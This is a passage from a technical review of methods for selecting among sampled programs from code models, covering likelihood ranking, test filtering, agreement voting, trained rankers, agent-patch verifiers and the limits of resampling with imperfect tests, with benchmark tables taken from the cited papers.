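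| BigCodeBench | Llama-3-8B | −17% | −8% | 17% |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-7B | −2% | 2% | 10% |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 36% | 35% | 40% |
| BigCodeBench | Llama-3-70B | 2% | 8% | 30% |

The sum beat random choice in ten of the twelve cases, a better result than it had with Codex. The pools were small and had no programs with syntax errors, so there were fewer chances for ranking errors. The sum still recovered only 11% of the gap on average, against 13% for Coder-Reviewer and 32% for CodeRSA. The paper didn't test the mean on its own.

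CodeRSA is much slower because the model has to score every candidate under every description, which means 110 scores for ten candidates. On MBPP+ with Qwen2.5-7B, it took 3.16 seconds per task, excluding the time to generate the candidates, compared with 0.22 seconds for ranking by the sum and 0.42 for Coder-Reviewer. When Coder-Reviewer was used to narrow the candidates to five beforehand, CodeRSA's time fell to 1.24 seconds and its accuracy hardly changed.

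### Calibration and programming languages

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Ranking needs only the weaker condition that, among the candidates for one task, those with higher scores are more likely to be correct. Whether this holds seems to depend on the programming language.

Joshi, Cambronero and colleagues (2022), in *Repair Is Nearly Generation*, present RING, a Microsoft system that uses Codex to fix small mistakes such as syntax errors in six languages. It gives the model the faulty program, the error message and some examples of similar errors with their fixes. It then ranks the proposed repairs by mean log-probability. The last column follows from the published scores:

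| Language | First choice correct | Any of 50 correct | First choice as a share of any of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| C | 63% | 70% | 90% |
| Excel formulas | 82% | 92% | 89% |
| Power Fx | 71% | 87% | 82% |
| JavaScript | 46% | 64% | 72% |
| PowerShell | 10% | 27% | 37% |

When RING found a correct repair, it usually ranked a wrong one above it in PowerShell but almost never did in Python. However, a Python or C repair only had to parse or compile and stay close to the original, while repairs in other languages had to match a reference answer. In Python, most of the 50 candidates may also have been correct, in which case any selector would have done well, and the paper gives no score for random choice to check this against.

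Joshi and colleagues assessed calibration by comparing the mean log-probabilities of successful and failed first choices. Successes clearly scored higher for Excel and C. The difference was smaller for Power Fx, and for PowerShell, failures tended to score higher than successes.

They suspect that Codex saw little PowerShell during training. Correct repairs in the less popular languages did score lower on average than correct repairs in JavaScript. But this can't be the full explanation, because correct Excel repairs also scored low, and the ranking worked well for Excel. Because of the lower scores, a fixed threshold won't carry over between languages, and one chosen for JavaScript could reject many correct Excel formulas.

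Like Rathnasuriya and Yang's results, the reversal in PowerShell comes from comparing programs for different tasks, so it doesn't prove that the ranking did worse than random choice.

### Verilog and decompilation

*Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (August 2026) reports worse results for Verilog, another specialised language. It ranked ten candidates by mean log-probability for each of six open models on two benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the top-ranked program did worse than greedy decoding.

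The paper makes the loss from ranking look larger than it was. It compares an average of 35.5% for ranking on VerilogEval-v2 with 54.0% for greedy decoding, but the greedy average also includes three stronger commercial models, such as GPT-5, that had no log-probabilities to rank by. For the six models that had them, greedy decoding averages 41.8%, so the loss is 6.3 points instead of 18.5. On the other benchmark, ResBench, the corresponding loss is 5.7 points.

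The paper attributes the poor result to the difference between Verilog and the code that the models trained on, but greedy decoding did better using the same probabilities. The study sampled its candidates at a temperature of 1.0, which probably made them worse on average than the greedy program. Ranking may have beaten random choice among those candidates, but not by enough to match greedy decoding. Either way, generating one greedy program took less computation than generating and ranking ten, and the greedy program was more often correct than the top-ranked one. Adding a reviewer score left the averages on the two benchmarks almost unchanged, at 35.4% and 39.9%.

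The results are better for decompilation. Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026), in *Decaf*, trained a model of 22 billion parameters to turn compiled programs back into C, and had it write 32 candidates for each function. Their log-probability score is one of the compromises mentioned earlier, and divides the sum by

$$\left(\frac{5+T}{6}\right)^{0.6}$$

where T is the number of tokens. (In the opening example it would choose the repetitive program C.)

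They compared it with two selectors that compile each candidate and check the result against the original binary. One counts how many bytes differ, and the other is a trained model that judges whether the two do the same thing. "Stripped" binaries have lost their function names, and O0 and O2 are compiler settings without and with optimisation:

| Functions | One sample | Log-probability | Byte difference | Trained ranker |
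|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, stripped, O0 | 68.1% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Real, stripped, O2 | 59.1% | 64.2% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Real, unstripped, O0 | 61.3% | 71.2% | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Real, unstripped, O2 | 53.8% | 66.1% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
| Synth, unstripped, O0 | 70.3% | 79.5% | 84.6% | 86.9% |
| Synth, unstripped, O2 | 47.5% | 62.5% | 53.6% | 54.5% |

Ranking by log-probability beat a single sample on all six sets, by 3 to 15 points. On the last set, it also beat both selectors that could compare candidates with the original binary. Shypula and colleagues note this result but don't explain it. With up to 1,000 functions per set, an 8-point lead is unlikely to be chance, but it may be specific to their model. When they ranked candidates from an older decompilation model on the same set, log-probability scored 25.8% and the trained ranker 38.0%.

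On the other five sets, having the binary helped far more than the model's confidence did. For stripped real functions at O2, the paper reports an oracle score of 88.3%, so log-probability closed about 17% of the gap and the trained ranker 85%.

### Weak models and models trained by reinforcement learning

While testing CodeRanker, Inala and colleagues found another failure with GPT-Neo 125M, a very small model, on their APPS validation set. Choosing by the model's own probabilities lowered the score for one program from 1.4% to 1.0% and for five programs from 5.2% to 3.7%. They don't state whether they divided by length, so the result isn't evidence against the mean in particular.

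It is weak evidence against the sum as well. The validation set has 600 tasks, so the drop from 1.4% to 1.0% is only two or three tasks. About one in 70 programs in these pools was correct, so to choose well, a selector would have had to rank one or two correct programs above nearly a hundred wrong ones. The largest loss in the CodeRSA tests likewise came from the model with the lowest score, Llama-3-8B on BigCodeBench, where 15% of candidates were correct. But ranking doesn't always fail when the success rate is low. The older decompilation model solved only 24% of stripped real functions at O2 with one sample and 34% after ranking by log-probability.

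Reinforcement learning may also affect how well ranking works, because it changes the probabilities the ranking depends on. In the Verilog study, CodeV-R1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, had the largest loss on VerilogEval-v2. It solved 56.4% of tasks with greedy decoding and 43.6% after ranking. On ResBench it lost 10.7 points, but so did Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a general coding model. One model's results aren't enough to separate the effect of its training from that of the language or the reasoning. The reward used in training probably matters too, as it did in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

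### When to use it

Ranking by the mean worked best on short Python functions written by models that were strong for their time, where it beat random choice by 10 points or more. It is a reasonable choice for similar tasks if the system can't run the code, and filtering out degenerate programs first adds almost no work. For a less common language or a weak model, greedy decoding is the safer default until a test shows that ranking does better.

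Such a test needs a few hundred tasks with reliable tests, in the language the system will use. It should compare the sum and the mean with random choice and greedy decoding. If the mean beats random choice but not greedy decoding, as may have happened with Verilog, the developer can try a lower temperature before giving up on ranking. If the mean's score falls as the pool grows, reading some top-ranked programs should show whether they are degenerate programs, which a filter can remove, or ordinary programs that solve the wrong task.

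## Choosing by tests, agreement or a trained ranker

Ranking by log-probability uses only what the model computed while writing the candidates. A selector can get more information by running the candidates or by having a second model read them. Running them requires test inputs and a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty or malicious program can't do damage. The usefulness of the results depends heavily on where the inputs come from.

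### Filtering by visible tests

The worked examples in APPS problems can serve as visible tests. Chen and colleagues filtered Codex's programs with three examples per problem:

1. Codex wrote 1,000 programs for each problem.
2. The evaluator ran every program on the three examples and kept those that passed all of them.
3. The evaluator applied the pass@k estimator to the surviving programs only.

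They call the result filtered pass@k. For k = 1, it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor is correct. The last row follows from their scores:

| Score | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random program | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| Any of 100 random programs | 20.20% | 2.04% | 1.05% |
| One program that passes the examples | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% |
| Any of five that pass the examples | 24.52% | 3.23% | 3.08% |
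| Any of all 1,000 (oracle) | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |
| Share of the gap recovered with one program | 89% | 70% | 94% |

On introductory problems, one filtered program did better than an oracle choosing from 100 random ones. But the filter chose from 1,000 programs, so its ceiling was 25.02%, which left a selection gap of 2.2 points. On competition problems, about one program in 5,000 was correct, yet on those that Codex could solve at all, a program that passed the three examples was correct 94% of the time.

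Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every k, and a lower temperature would have raised the score for one random program. The share recovered would then be slightly lower, but tuning the temperature could hardly close a gap of 18 points.

The examples were less useful for judging speed. On interview problems, the filter delivered a correct program 2.64% of the time. A further 3.14% of the time, it delivered one that gave no wrong answers but exceeded the three-second limit on at least one scoring test.

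### Agreement between programs

Many tasks come without examples, and even when they have them, hundreds of candidates may pass them all. A system can then compare the candidates' outputs on the same inputs. Correct programs give the same outputs, while wrong ones are often wrong in different ways, so a large group of programs with matching outputs is more likely to be correct.

AlphaCode chooses by agreement after filtering programs with the example tests. A separate model writes new inputs for the problem, without the expected outputs. The system runs the remaining programs on these inputs, groups those whose outputs are identical, and submits one program from each group, starting with the largest. With a single submission, this amounts to a majority vote, which fails if one particular mistake is more common than the right answer.

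CodeT, from Chen, Zhang and colleagues, has the model write complete tests, including the expected outputs:

1. The model writes a pool of programs and, separately, a set of tests.
2. The system runs every program on every test.
3. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and chooses a program from the group with the highest product.

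Suppose there are ten programs:

| Group | Programs | Tests they pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

CodeT chooses from group B, whereas counting only programs would favour A and counting only tests would favour C. Multiplying the two counts limits the effect of a wrong test that few programs pass, or of a lone program that happens to pass several wrong tests. Choosing from 100 candidates this way, CodeT reached 65.8% on HumanEval.

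Grouping programs that behave identically makes agreement all or nothing. The alternative is to give credit for partial agreement. With n candidates and M test inputs, the score of candidate c is

$$\frac{1}{nM}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[c(i_m)=c_j(i_m)\big]$$

where c(i_m) is the candidate's output on input m, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

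*Formalizing Test-Time Compute for Function-Level Code Generation* (Li, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compared partial and strict agreement on programs from CodeLlama-7B. With inputs written by the model itself, partial agreement scored 46.0% on HumanEval+ and strict agreement 36.1%. Adding more of these inputs helped partial agreement but hurt strict agreement, probably because some of the inputs are invalid. Two correct programs may handle an invalid input differently, and the strict rule puts them in separate groups if they differ on even one input.

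### How near running the programs comes to the oracle

The paper by Li, Fernandes and colleagues is the published version of *DOCE*, and the two versions together compare most of these selectors on the same pools of 50 programs. HumanEval+ and MBPP-S+ (the sanitized MBPP tasks) have over 35 times as many scoring tests as the originals:

| Selector | HumanEval+ | MBPP-S+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
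| Random choice | 30.2% | 41.9% | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding (no pool) | 39.0% | 44.8% | 13.4% |
| Highest mean log-probability | 38.7% | 42.6% | 16.3% |
| CodeT | 43.3% | 49.4% | 19.6% |
| Partial agreement on model-written inputs | 46.0% | 48.7% | 20.8% |
| Visible tests | 59.7% | 60.8% | 29.6% |
| Visible tests, then partial agreement on model-written inputs | 64.2% | 61.6% | 32.0% |
| Visible tests, then strict agreement on scoring inputs | 71.8% | 69.4% | 33.0% |
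| Oracle | 76.2% | 72.0% | 44.1% |

The visible tests, which are few but trustworthy, recovered 64%, 63% and 53% of the gap on the three benchmarks on their own. CodeT, which uses a hundred or more tests written by the model, recovered 20% to 28%, and mean log-probability recovered 2% to 18%. Adding partial agreement after the visible tests raised their shares to 74%, 65% and 61%. On the first two benchmarks, this was the best result for a system that has only the task description and its examples. On LiveCodeBench, ranking the programs that passed the visible tests by mean log-probability did slightly better, at 32.5%. Adding CodeT after the visible tests gave 58.7% on HumanEval+, slightly worse than the visible tests alone.

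The strict-agreement row comes within 5 points of the oracle on the two easier benchmarks, but it uses the inputs of the scoring tests, though not the expected outputs. A deployed system wouldn't have those inputs, so the row is better read as an estimate of how much good test inputs help. *DOCE* found that 20 inputs were enough on HumanEval+ and 5 on MBPP-S+. Even with the scoring inputs, strict agreement fell 11 points short of the oracle on LiveCodeBench, whose contest problems are harder.

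Two choices in the experiment favour visible tests. Some of the visible tests may also be scoring tests, and the researchers chose the sampling temperature at which filtering by visible tests worked best. That temperature was 1.6 on the first two benchmarks, high enough to produce many broken programs that are easy to reject. The filter still scored 16 to 21 points higher than greedy decoding.

In the published version, a rule that only requires a program to run on the scoring inputs without an error scores 69.8% on HumanEval+, which is hard to believe. The pool contains a correct program for 76.2% of the tasks, so on those tasks about 92% of the programs that ran would have to be correct, yet the model's greedy output is correct only 39% of the time. The same rule gains only 1.5 points on LiveCodeBench. Strict agreement without visible tests scores 49.5% in the preprint but 69.5% in the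 published paper. With visible tests applied first, the versions differ by less than 2 points on HumanEval+ and MBPP-S+, so those results look more reliable, but the published score on LiveCodeBench is 5.7 points lower.

### Trained rankers

A trained ranker reads the task and the program and predicts whether the program is correct. It can therefore rank code that is unfinished or needs software that isn't installed, neither of which a system can easily run. Inala and colleagues built CodeRanker as follows:

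1. A code model wrote 100 programs for each training task in APPS.
2. The researchers ran the programs on the unit tests and labelled each one as correct, as stopping with an error, or as giving a wrong output. Some versions of the ranker used finer labels, such as the type of error or the line that caused it.
3. They trained CodeBERT, a model of 125 million parameters that reads code, to predict the label from the task description and the program.
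4. When choosing among new programs, the ranker sorts them by the predicted probability of the label "correct".

Only the training stage needs tests and a sandbox. Rankers trained on just two labels, correct and wrong, did clearly worse than rankers trained on more labels, especially when ranking programs from the smaller code models. Few of those programs were correct, and the extra labels gave the ranker more to learn from.

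With Codex, CodeRanker gained 13.6 points on the APPS validation tasks but only 0.7 on the test tasks. The validation set excluded tasks that Codex never solved. When such tasks are also excluded from the test set, the gain there is still only 2.9 points, from 15.8% to 18.7%.

Another likely cause is that the validation tasks came from the same half of APPS as the ranker's training tasks. The researchers also used the validation score to choose among five sets of labels and to decide which of 30 rounds of training to keep. With 600 tasks, choosing the highest-scoring version could raise the score by a few points through luck, but probably not by ten. The results for GPT-J, an open model, also suggest that the ranker did worse on the test tasks. For GPT-J's programs, the ranker recovered 14% of the gap on the validation set but only about 4% on the test set, even though the validation set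 wasn't built around those programs and GPT-J's oracle score there was only 48.8%.

CodeRanker learns to classify every program, including those that would never reach the top of the list. Top Pass, from Lyu and colleagues, trains the ranker for the top k instead. Ranked pass@k depends only on whether fewer than k wrong programs rank above the highest-ranked correct one, so training concentrates on placing good correct programs above the strongest wrong ones. Top Pass raised ChatGPT's score on CodeContests from 2.9% to 7.3%.

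A ranker may not transfer to programs unlike those it trained on. *DOCE* also tested CodeScore, a general-purpose model trained to predict whether code will pass its tests. It scored 30.2% on HumanEval+, the same as random choice, and beat random choice by less than a percentage point on LiveCodeBench.

### Many programs from a small model or one from a large model

A team with a fixed computing budget could run a large model once or a small one several times. Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024), in *The Larger the Better?*, compared these options using Code Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Generating one program with the 70B model took about as much computation as generating five with the 13B model or ten with the 7B model. In the time the 70B model took to generate one program, the 13B model could generate about eight and the 7B model about fourteen.

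Four programs from the 13B model therefore cost less than one from the 70B model by either measure. The last column follows from the scores, and gives the share of the gap that a selector would have to recover for the 13B model to match the 70B model:

| Benchmark | 70B, one program | 13B, one program | 13B, any of four | Share needed to match 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 46.7% | 32.7% | 56.2% | 60% |
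| MBPP | 57.3% | 42.3% | 62.5% | 74% |
| APPS introductory | 22.6% | 10.3% | 23.1% | 96% |
| APPS interview | 5.5% | 2.2% | 5.9% | 89% |
| APPS competition | 1.7% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 73% |

The 13B model wins on all five benchmarks if a problem counts as solved when any of its four programs is correct. These are oracle scores, because Hassid and colleagues used all the available unit tests to choose among the programs. In the previous comparison, selecting with the visible tests recovered 53% to 64% of the gap. A selector that did as well here would bring the 13B model roughly level on HumanEval and leave it behind on the other four benchmarks. This is only a rough guide, because the two experiments used different models and pool sizes.

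Hassid and colleagues also studied how to choose a program when no tests are available. They took 2,000 programs per task from the 7B model and ranked them by mean log-probability, computed with each of the four models in turn. Larger models ranked better, and even ranking with the 7B model itself could beat its greedy decoding. But for the same running time, greedy decoding with a larger model was always better than ranking many programs from the small one. Adding LEVER, a trained verifier that normally also uses the results of running the code, didn't help when those results were unavailable.

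Which model does better depends on the metric. The 70B model has the higher pass@k when both models write the same number of programs. For a fixed computing budget, the smaller models usually do better if an oracle chooses the program, but running the larger model once is better if the system has to choose by likelihood.

### Choosing among attempts by software agents

Software agents are language models with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. One attempt is a whole working session that ends in a patch, a set of changes to a project's code. Each attempt takes a lot of compute, so pools of attempts are usually smaller than those for short functions.

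In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of how much repeated attempts might help. They ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues whose fixes each change a single file. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt succeeded on 56% of them.

Brown and colleagues note that 56% exceeds the 43% of the best single-attempt system at the time. However, the 56% is an oracle score, because they selected attempts using the benchmark's own tests, which gave inconsistent results for 11.3% of the issues. Their cost comparison also relies on an oracle score. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue cost about $11 in total and included a solution for 29.6% of the issues, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. To match Claude's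 score, a selector would have to recover 79% of the gap between DeepSeek's single-attempt score and 29.6%.

More recent studies report what a selector actually achieved. Each row gives three scores on one pool, and the last column follows from them:

| Study and agent's model | Benchmark | Attempts | One attempt | Selected | Oracle | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
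| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-30B | SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| Kwok and colleagues, three models | SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Kwok and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |

The first two rows come from Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*. Their selector works from a checklist:

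1. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the project and writes a list of things that a good fix should do. It gives each item a weight from 1 to 3.
2. GPT-5 reads each patch and marks every item as met or not met, without running any code.
3. The patch's score is the total weight of the items it meets, divided by the total weight of all the items.

They compared this with four other selectors on the same 16 attempts:

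| Selector | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5's direct judgement of the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |

Running tests was the best method for short functions but came second to last here. A model wrote these tests, though, and model-written tests had also done much worse than visible ones in the experiments on functions. In a large project, the tests have to run in the project's environment as well as tell good patches from bad ones. They still recovered more than a third of the gap, about as much as choosing the patch most similar to the others did with Qwen3-32B.

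The checklist's gain is large, but it relies on models much stronger than the one writing the patches. Claude Opus 4.5, another model in the Claude family, solves 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt, more than the oracle's score on either pool. Anyone with access to such models would probably do better by having them fix the issues directly. The checklist is more useful when the strong model can't write the patches itself, for example because that would cost too much.

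Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, did the reverse and used an older, cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge attempts by stronger ones. A judge that gives whole-number scores often produces ties, in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks in a computer's command line. Kwok and colleagues avoid ties by using the judge's token probabilities:

1. The judge reads the task and two attempts, and scores each attempt on a 20-point scale.
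2. The system takes the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge gives to each, instead of only the most probable score.
3. It repeats the scoring eight times for each of three criteria: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output is right and whether its logs show errors.
4. It compares the attempts in a tournament and submits the one with the best average result.

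For example, suppose the judge gives one attempt a 60% chance of scoring 15 and a 40% chance of scoring 14, and gives another a 90% chance of 15 and a 10% chance of 14. Taking the most probable score ties them at 15, while the probability-weighted averages are 14.6 and 14.9. These probabilities describe the judge's opinion of the attempt, whereas ranking by likelihood uses probabilities that describe how predictable the code is.

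The gains were modest. On Terminal-Bench V2, the 3.4-point gain is about three of 89 tasks. The SWE-bench pool held one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, and the 76.1% is the average of their scores. Always submitting the Opus attempt would have scored 76.8%. The selector beat that by 1.4 points, or seven of 500 tasks, which could be chance.

The shares recovered are lower than in the checklist study, but the judge was weaker, the pools were smaller and the agents were much better to begin with. These results don't show how much each difference mattered. In both of Kwok and colleagues' pools, the oracle solved about 6 points more than the selector, so a better selector could still improve results even with strong agents.

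A verifier trained for this job can do better than one trained on other data. *SWE-World* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to simulate the checking of a patch, without setting up the project to run its tests. Using this verifier to choose from eight attempts raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier verifiers reached 59.4% and 59.6%, and one of them stopped improving after about five attempts. A verifier can be useful even if it misjudges many individual patches. *SWE-Master* (2026) used the same approach and compared its predictions with real test runs. Of the patches that the simulation predicted would pass, 78% did, and it recognised 71% of the patches that really passed.

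### The cost of choosing

Reading long attempts can cost more than producing them. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, measured this for a common four-stage method:

1. A verifier model reads all 16 attempts and keeps the better half.
2. The system runs the project's existing tests on the remaining patches, to check that they haven't broken anything.
3. It runs new tests written by a model.
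4. The verifier's scores decide among the patches that are left.

For the agent DeepSWE-Preview, generating 16 attempts took about 850,000 tokens per issue, and choosing among them took another 1,035,000. The tokens spent on choosing could have generated about 19 more attempts, which would have raised the oracle's score but helped the user little without a way to choose among them.

LatentSift reduces the computation needed for the first stage. While an agent works, its model computes internal states, which are lists of numbers representing what it has read and written so far. LatentSift compares these states with stored ones from earlier successes and failures and keeps the attempts that look more like successes, so no model has to read the discarded attempts. This reduced the tokens used for choosing to 392,000, and the score was 60.1%, compared with 59.3% for the original method.

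Han and colleagues tested five versions of the first stage, including their own, on three agents. For any one agent, the best and worst versions differed by only 1 to 3 points, so cost may be a better reason than accuracy to choose between them. Every version used the same pools, but much of the selection happened in the later stages, which may have hidden larger differences between the verifiers.

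*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) saves work differently, by choosing between actions during the attempt. A small verifier scores the agent's next action, and the system generates alternatives only if the score falls below a threshold. It then takes the valid action with the highest score. This avoids completing several attempts and discarding all but one, but the verifier must detect a bad step before its consequences are visible.

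## When the evidence used for choosing is incomplete or wrong

A system with visible tests can keep generating programs until one passes, then deliver that one. However many attempts it makes, it doesn't reach the oracle's score, because it stops at the first program that passes, which may be wrong, instead of continuing until a program is correct. Each extra attempt could produce a correct program, but it could also produce a wrong one that passes the tests.

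### The ceiling on resampling

Suppose the model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the visible tests accept every correct program and a share f of the wrong ones. An attempt then passes with probability

$$s=p+(1-p)f$$

and a program that passes is correct with probability p/s. Earlier failures don't change this, because the attempts are independent. The chance of delivering a correct program within N attempts is therefore

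$$\frac{p}{s}\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)$$

As N grows, this approaches p/s, the probability that a program is correct given that it passes. No number of attempts can take it higher. The table shows two tasks on which the tests accept 5% of wrong programs:

| Attempts | p = 20%: oracle | Delivers correct | Delivers wrong | p = 1%: oracle | Delivers correct | Delivers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
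| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 78.0% | 15.6% | 9.6% | 7.7% | 38.1% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% | 63.4% | 16.8% | 83.0% |

With 100 attempts at the harder task, pass@100 is 63%, but the program the user receives is correct only 17% of the time. Passing the same tests is much weaker evidence of correctness on the harder task because many more of the programs are wrong.

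*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a more general version that covers tests or judges that reject some correct programs. If they accept a share τ of correct programs, an attempt passes with probability s = τp + (1 − p)f, and the ceiling is τp/s. Such rejections matter most when there are few attempts. With one attempt per issue on SWE-bench Verified, screening patches with a language model lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system had nothing else to submit when the model rejected a correct patch.

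### Why a weaker model may never catch up

A model's ceiling on a benchmark is the average of p/s over the tasks. If a weak model's ceiling is lower than a strong model's score with one attempt, the weak model can't match that score by resampling. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan looked for such cases in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

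One study used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to choose programs, and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to score them. The models ranged from CodeGen-6B and Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o, and each generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Of the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger suites more often. Several models could not match GPT-4o's score for a single program, however many programs they generated.

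Most of the effect came from tasks with weak tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. For example, CodeGen-6B wrote a program to return the positive numbers in a list, but the program also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Code Llama 7B's function for sorting number words dropped any repeated word.

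"False positive rate" has two meanings here. Stroebl and colleagues' ceiling depends on the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is lower for stronger models. Iyengar used their published samples to measure the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that it rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are probably subtler and harder for a few tests to catch.

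For example, suppose a weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass the tests. About 12% of its passing programs are then wrong. If a strong model writes a correct program 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only about 5% of its passing programs are wrong. An evaluator who changes the model therefore has to measure the tests' error rates again.

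### When another attempt does more harm than good

If delivering a false positive is no worse than delivering nothing, extra attempts do no harm apart from the computing they use. But a program with a hidden bug may be worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, each false positive a penalty of C, and a task with no passing program a value of zero.

On a task of known difficulty, another attempt is worthwhile if

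$$p>C\,f\,(1-p)$$

Equivalently, the ceiling p/s must exceed C/(1 + C). If a false positive does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, more than 80% of passing programs must be correct.

Usually the system doesn't know how hard the task is, but failed attempts give it a clue. Stroebl and colleagues' model of this has two kinds of task, with values based on Llama 3.1 8B. It solves 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of attempts at hard ones. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. After one failure, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. The chances of stopping at each attempt follow from these values:

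| Attempt | Delivers a correct program | Delivers a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

If a false positive costs as much as a correct program is worth, the system should stop after two attempts, because the third is more likely to deliver a wrong program than a correct one. If it costs twice as much, one attempt is best, and if it costs ten times as much, the system shouldn't try at all. (The paper's formula for the value of each attempt uses the updated chances of an easy or hard task where it should use the original ones. This changes the size of each value but not its sign, so the best number of attempts is the same.)

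The real samples gave similar results. Stroebl and colleagues put each task's 200 programs in random order 1,000 times and averaged the rewards. With a penalty of 4 for a false positive, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, and across their experiments it was often below ten. It was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models when the penalty was low, because their false-positive rate rose more slowly with extra attempts. The paper does not explain this slower rise.

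These numbers shouldn't be applied to current systems. The strongest model tested was GPT-4o, and newer models solve nearly all of HumanEval on the first attempt. The tests used for choosing were also written by people, and a deployed system often won't have such tests.

The results also depend on the extended tests being right. Stroebl and colleagues point out that if those tests miss bugs, the true share of false positives is higher than measured. But the tests can also reject correct programs, which would make the true share lower. The researchers removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. Those failures occurred mainly because the test software mishandled large numbers. Some remaining cases are debatable, such as a program that failed because it raised an error for an empty list instead of returning an empty list. The researchers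 expect such ambiguity to affect weak and strong models alike but didn't test this.

The ceiling applies whenever the attempts are independent and the tests accept some wrong programs, regardless of how old the models are or who wrote the tests.

### One false statement in the task

Many systems have the model write the tests as well as the programs. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when both are based on the same false information. For each task, a model wrote 64 candidate programs and a set of tests, and the selector chose the candidate that passed the most of those tests. Each prompt had up to three versions, which were the original, one with an irrelevant true sentence added, and one with a false statement added. The false statement was that the input is already sorted (HumanEval+ and MBPP) or that no input has a size over 100 (LiveCodeBench). The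 scoring tests were the same for every version.

The study uses three scores for a pool of 64:

- Selected@64 is the share of tasks on which the chosen program is correct. This is ranked pass@1.
- Oracle@64 is the share of tasks on which at least one candidate is correct.
- Trap@64 is the share of tasks on which the pool holds a correct program but the selector chooses a wrong one. This equals Oracle@64 minus Selected@64, so it is the selection gap.

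In the table, the first number in each cell is for the original prompt and the second for the prompt with the false statement. The last column follows from the others:

| Benchmark and model | One sample (%) | Selected@64 (%) | Oracle@64 (%) | Share recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, Qwen-7B | 78.0 → 70.4 | 82.1 → 77.0 | 94.5 → 89.9 | 25 → 34 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen-14B | 84.8 → 68.8 | 85.2 → 75.2 | 93.3 → 84.6 | 5 → 40 |
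| HumanEval+, Qwen-32B | 83.7 → 69.4 | 85.8 → 72.0 | 90.5 → 84.0 | 31 → 18 |
| HumanEval+, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 64.5 → 55.4 | 72.9 → 63.9 | 94.3 → 89.6 | 28 → 25 |
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o-mini | 83.2 → 70.4 | 86.7 → 73.3 | 95.3 → 86.7 | 28 → 18 |
| MBPP, Qwen-7B | 65.6 → 57.4 | 72.6 → 64.7 | 83.6 → 84.0 | 39 → 27 |
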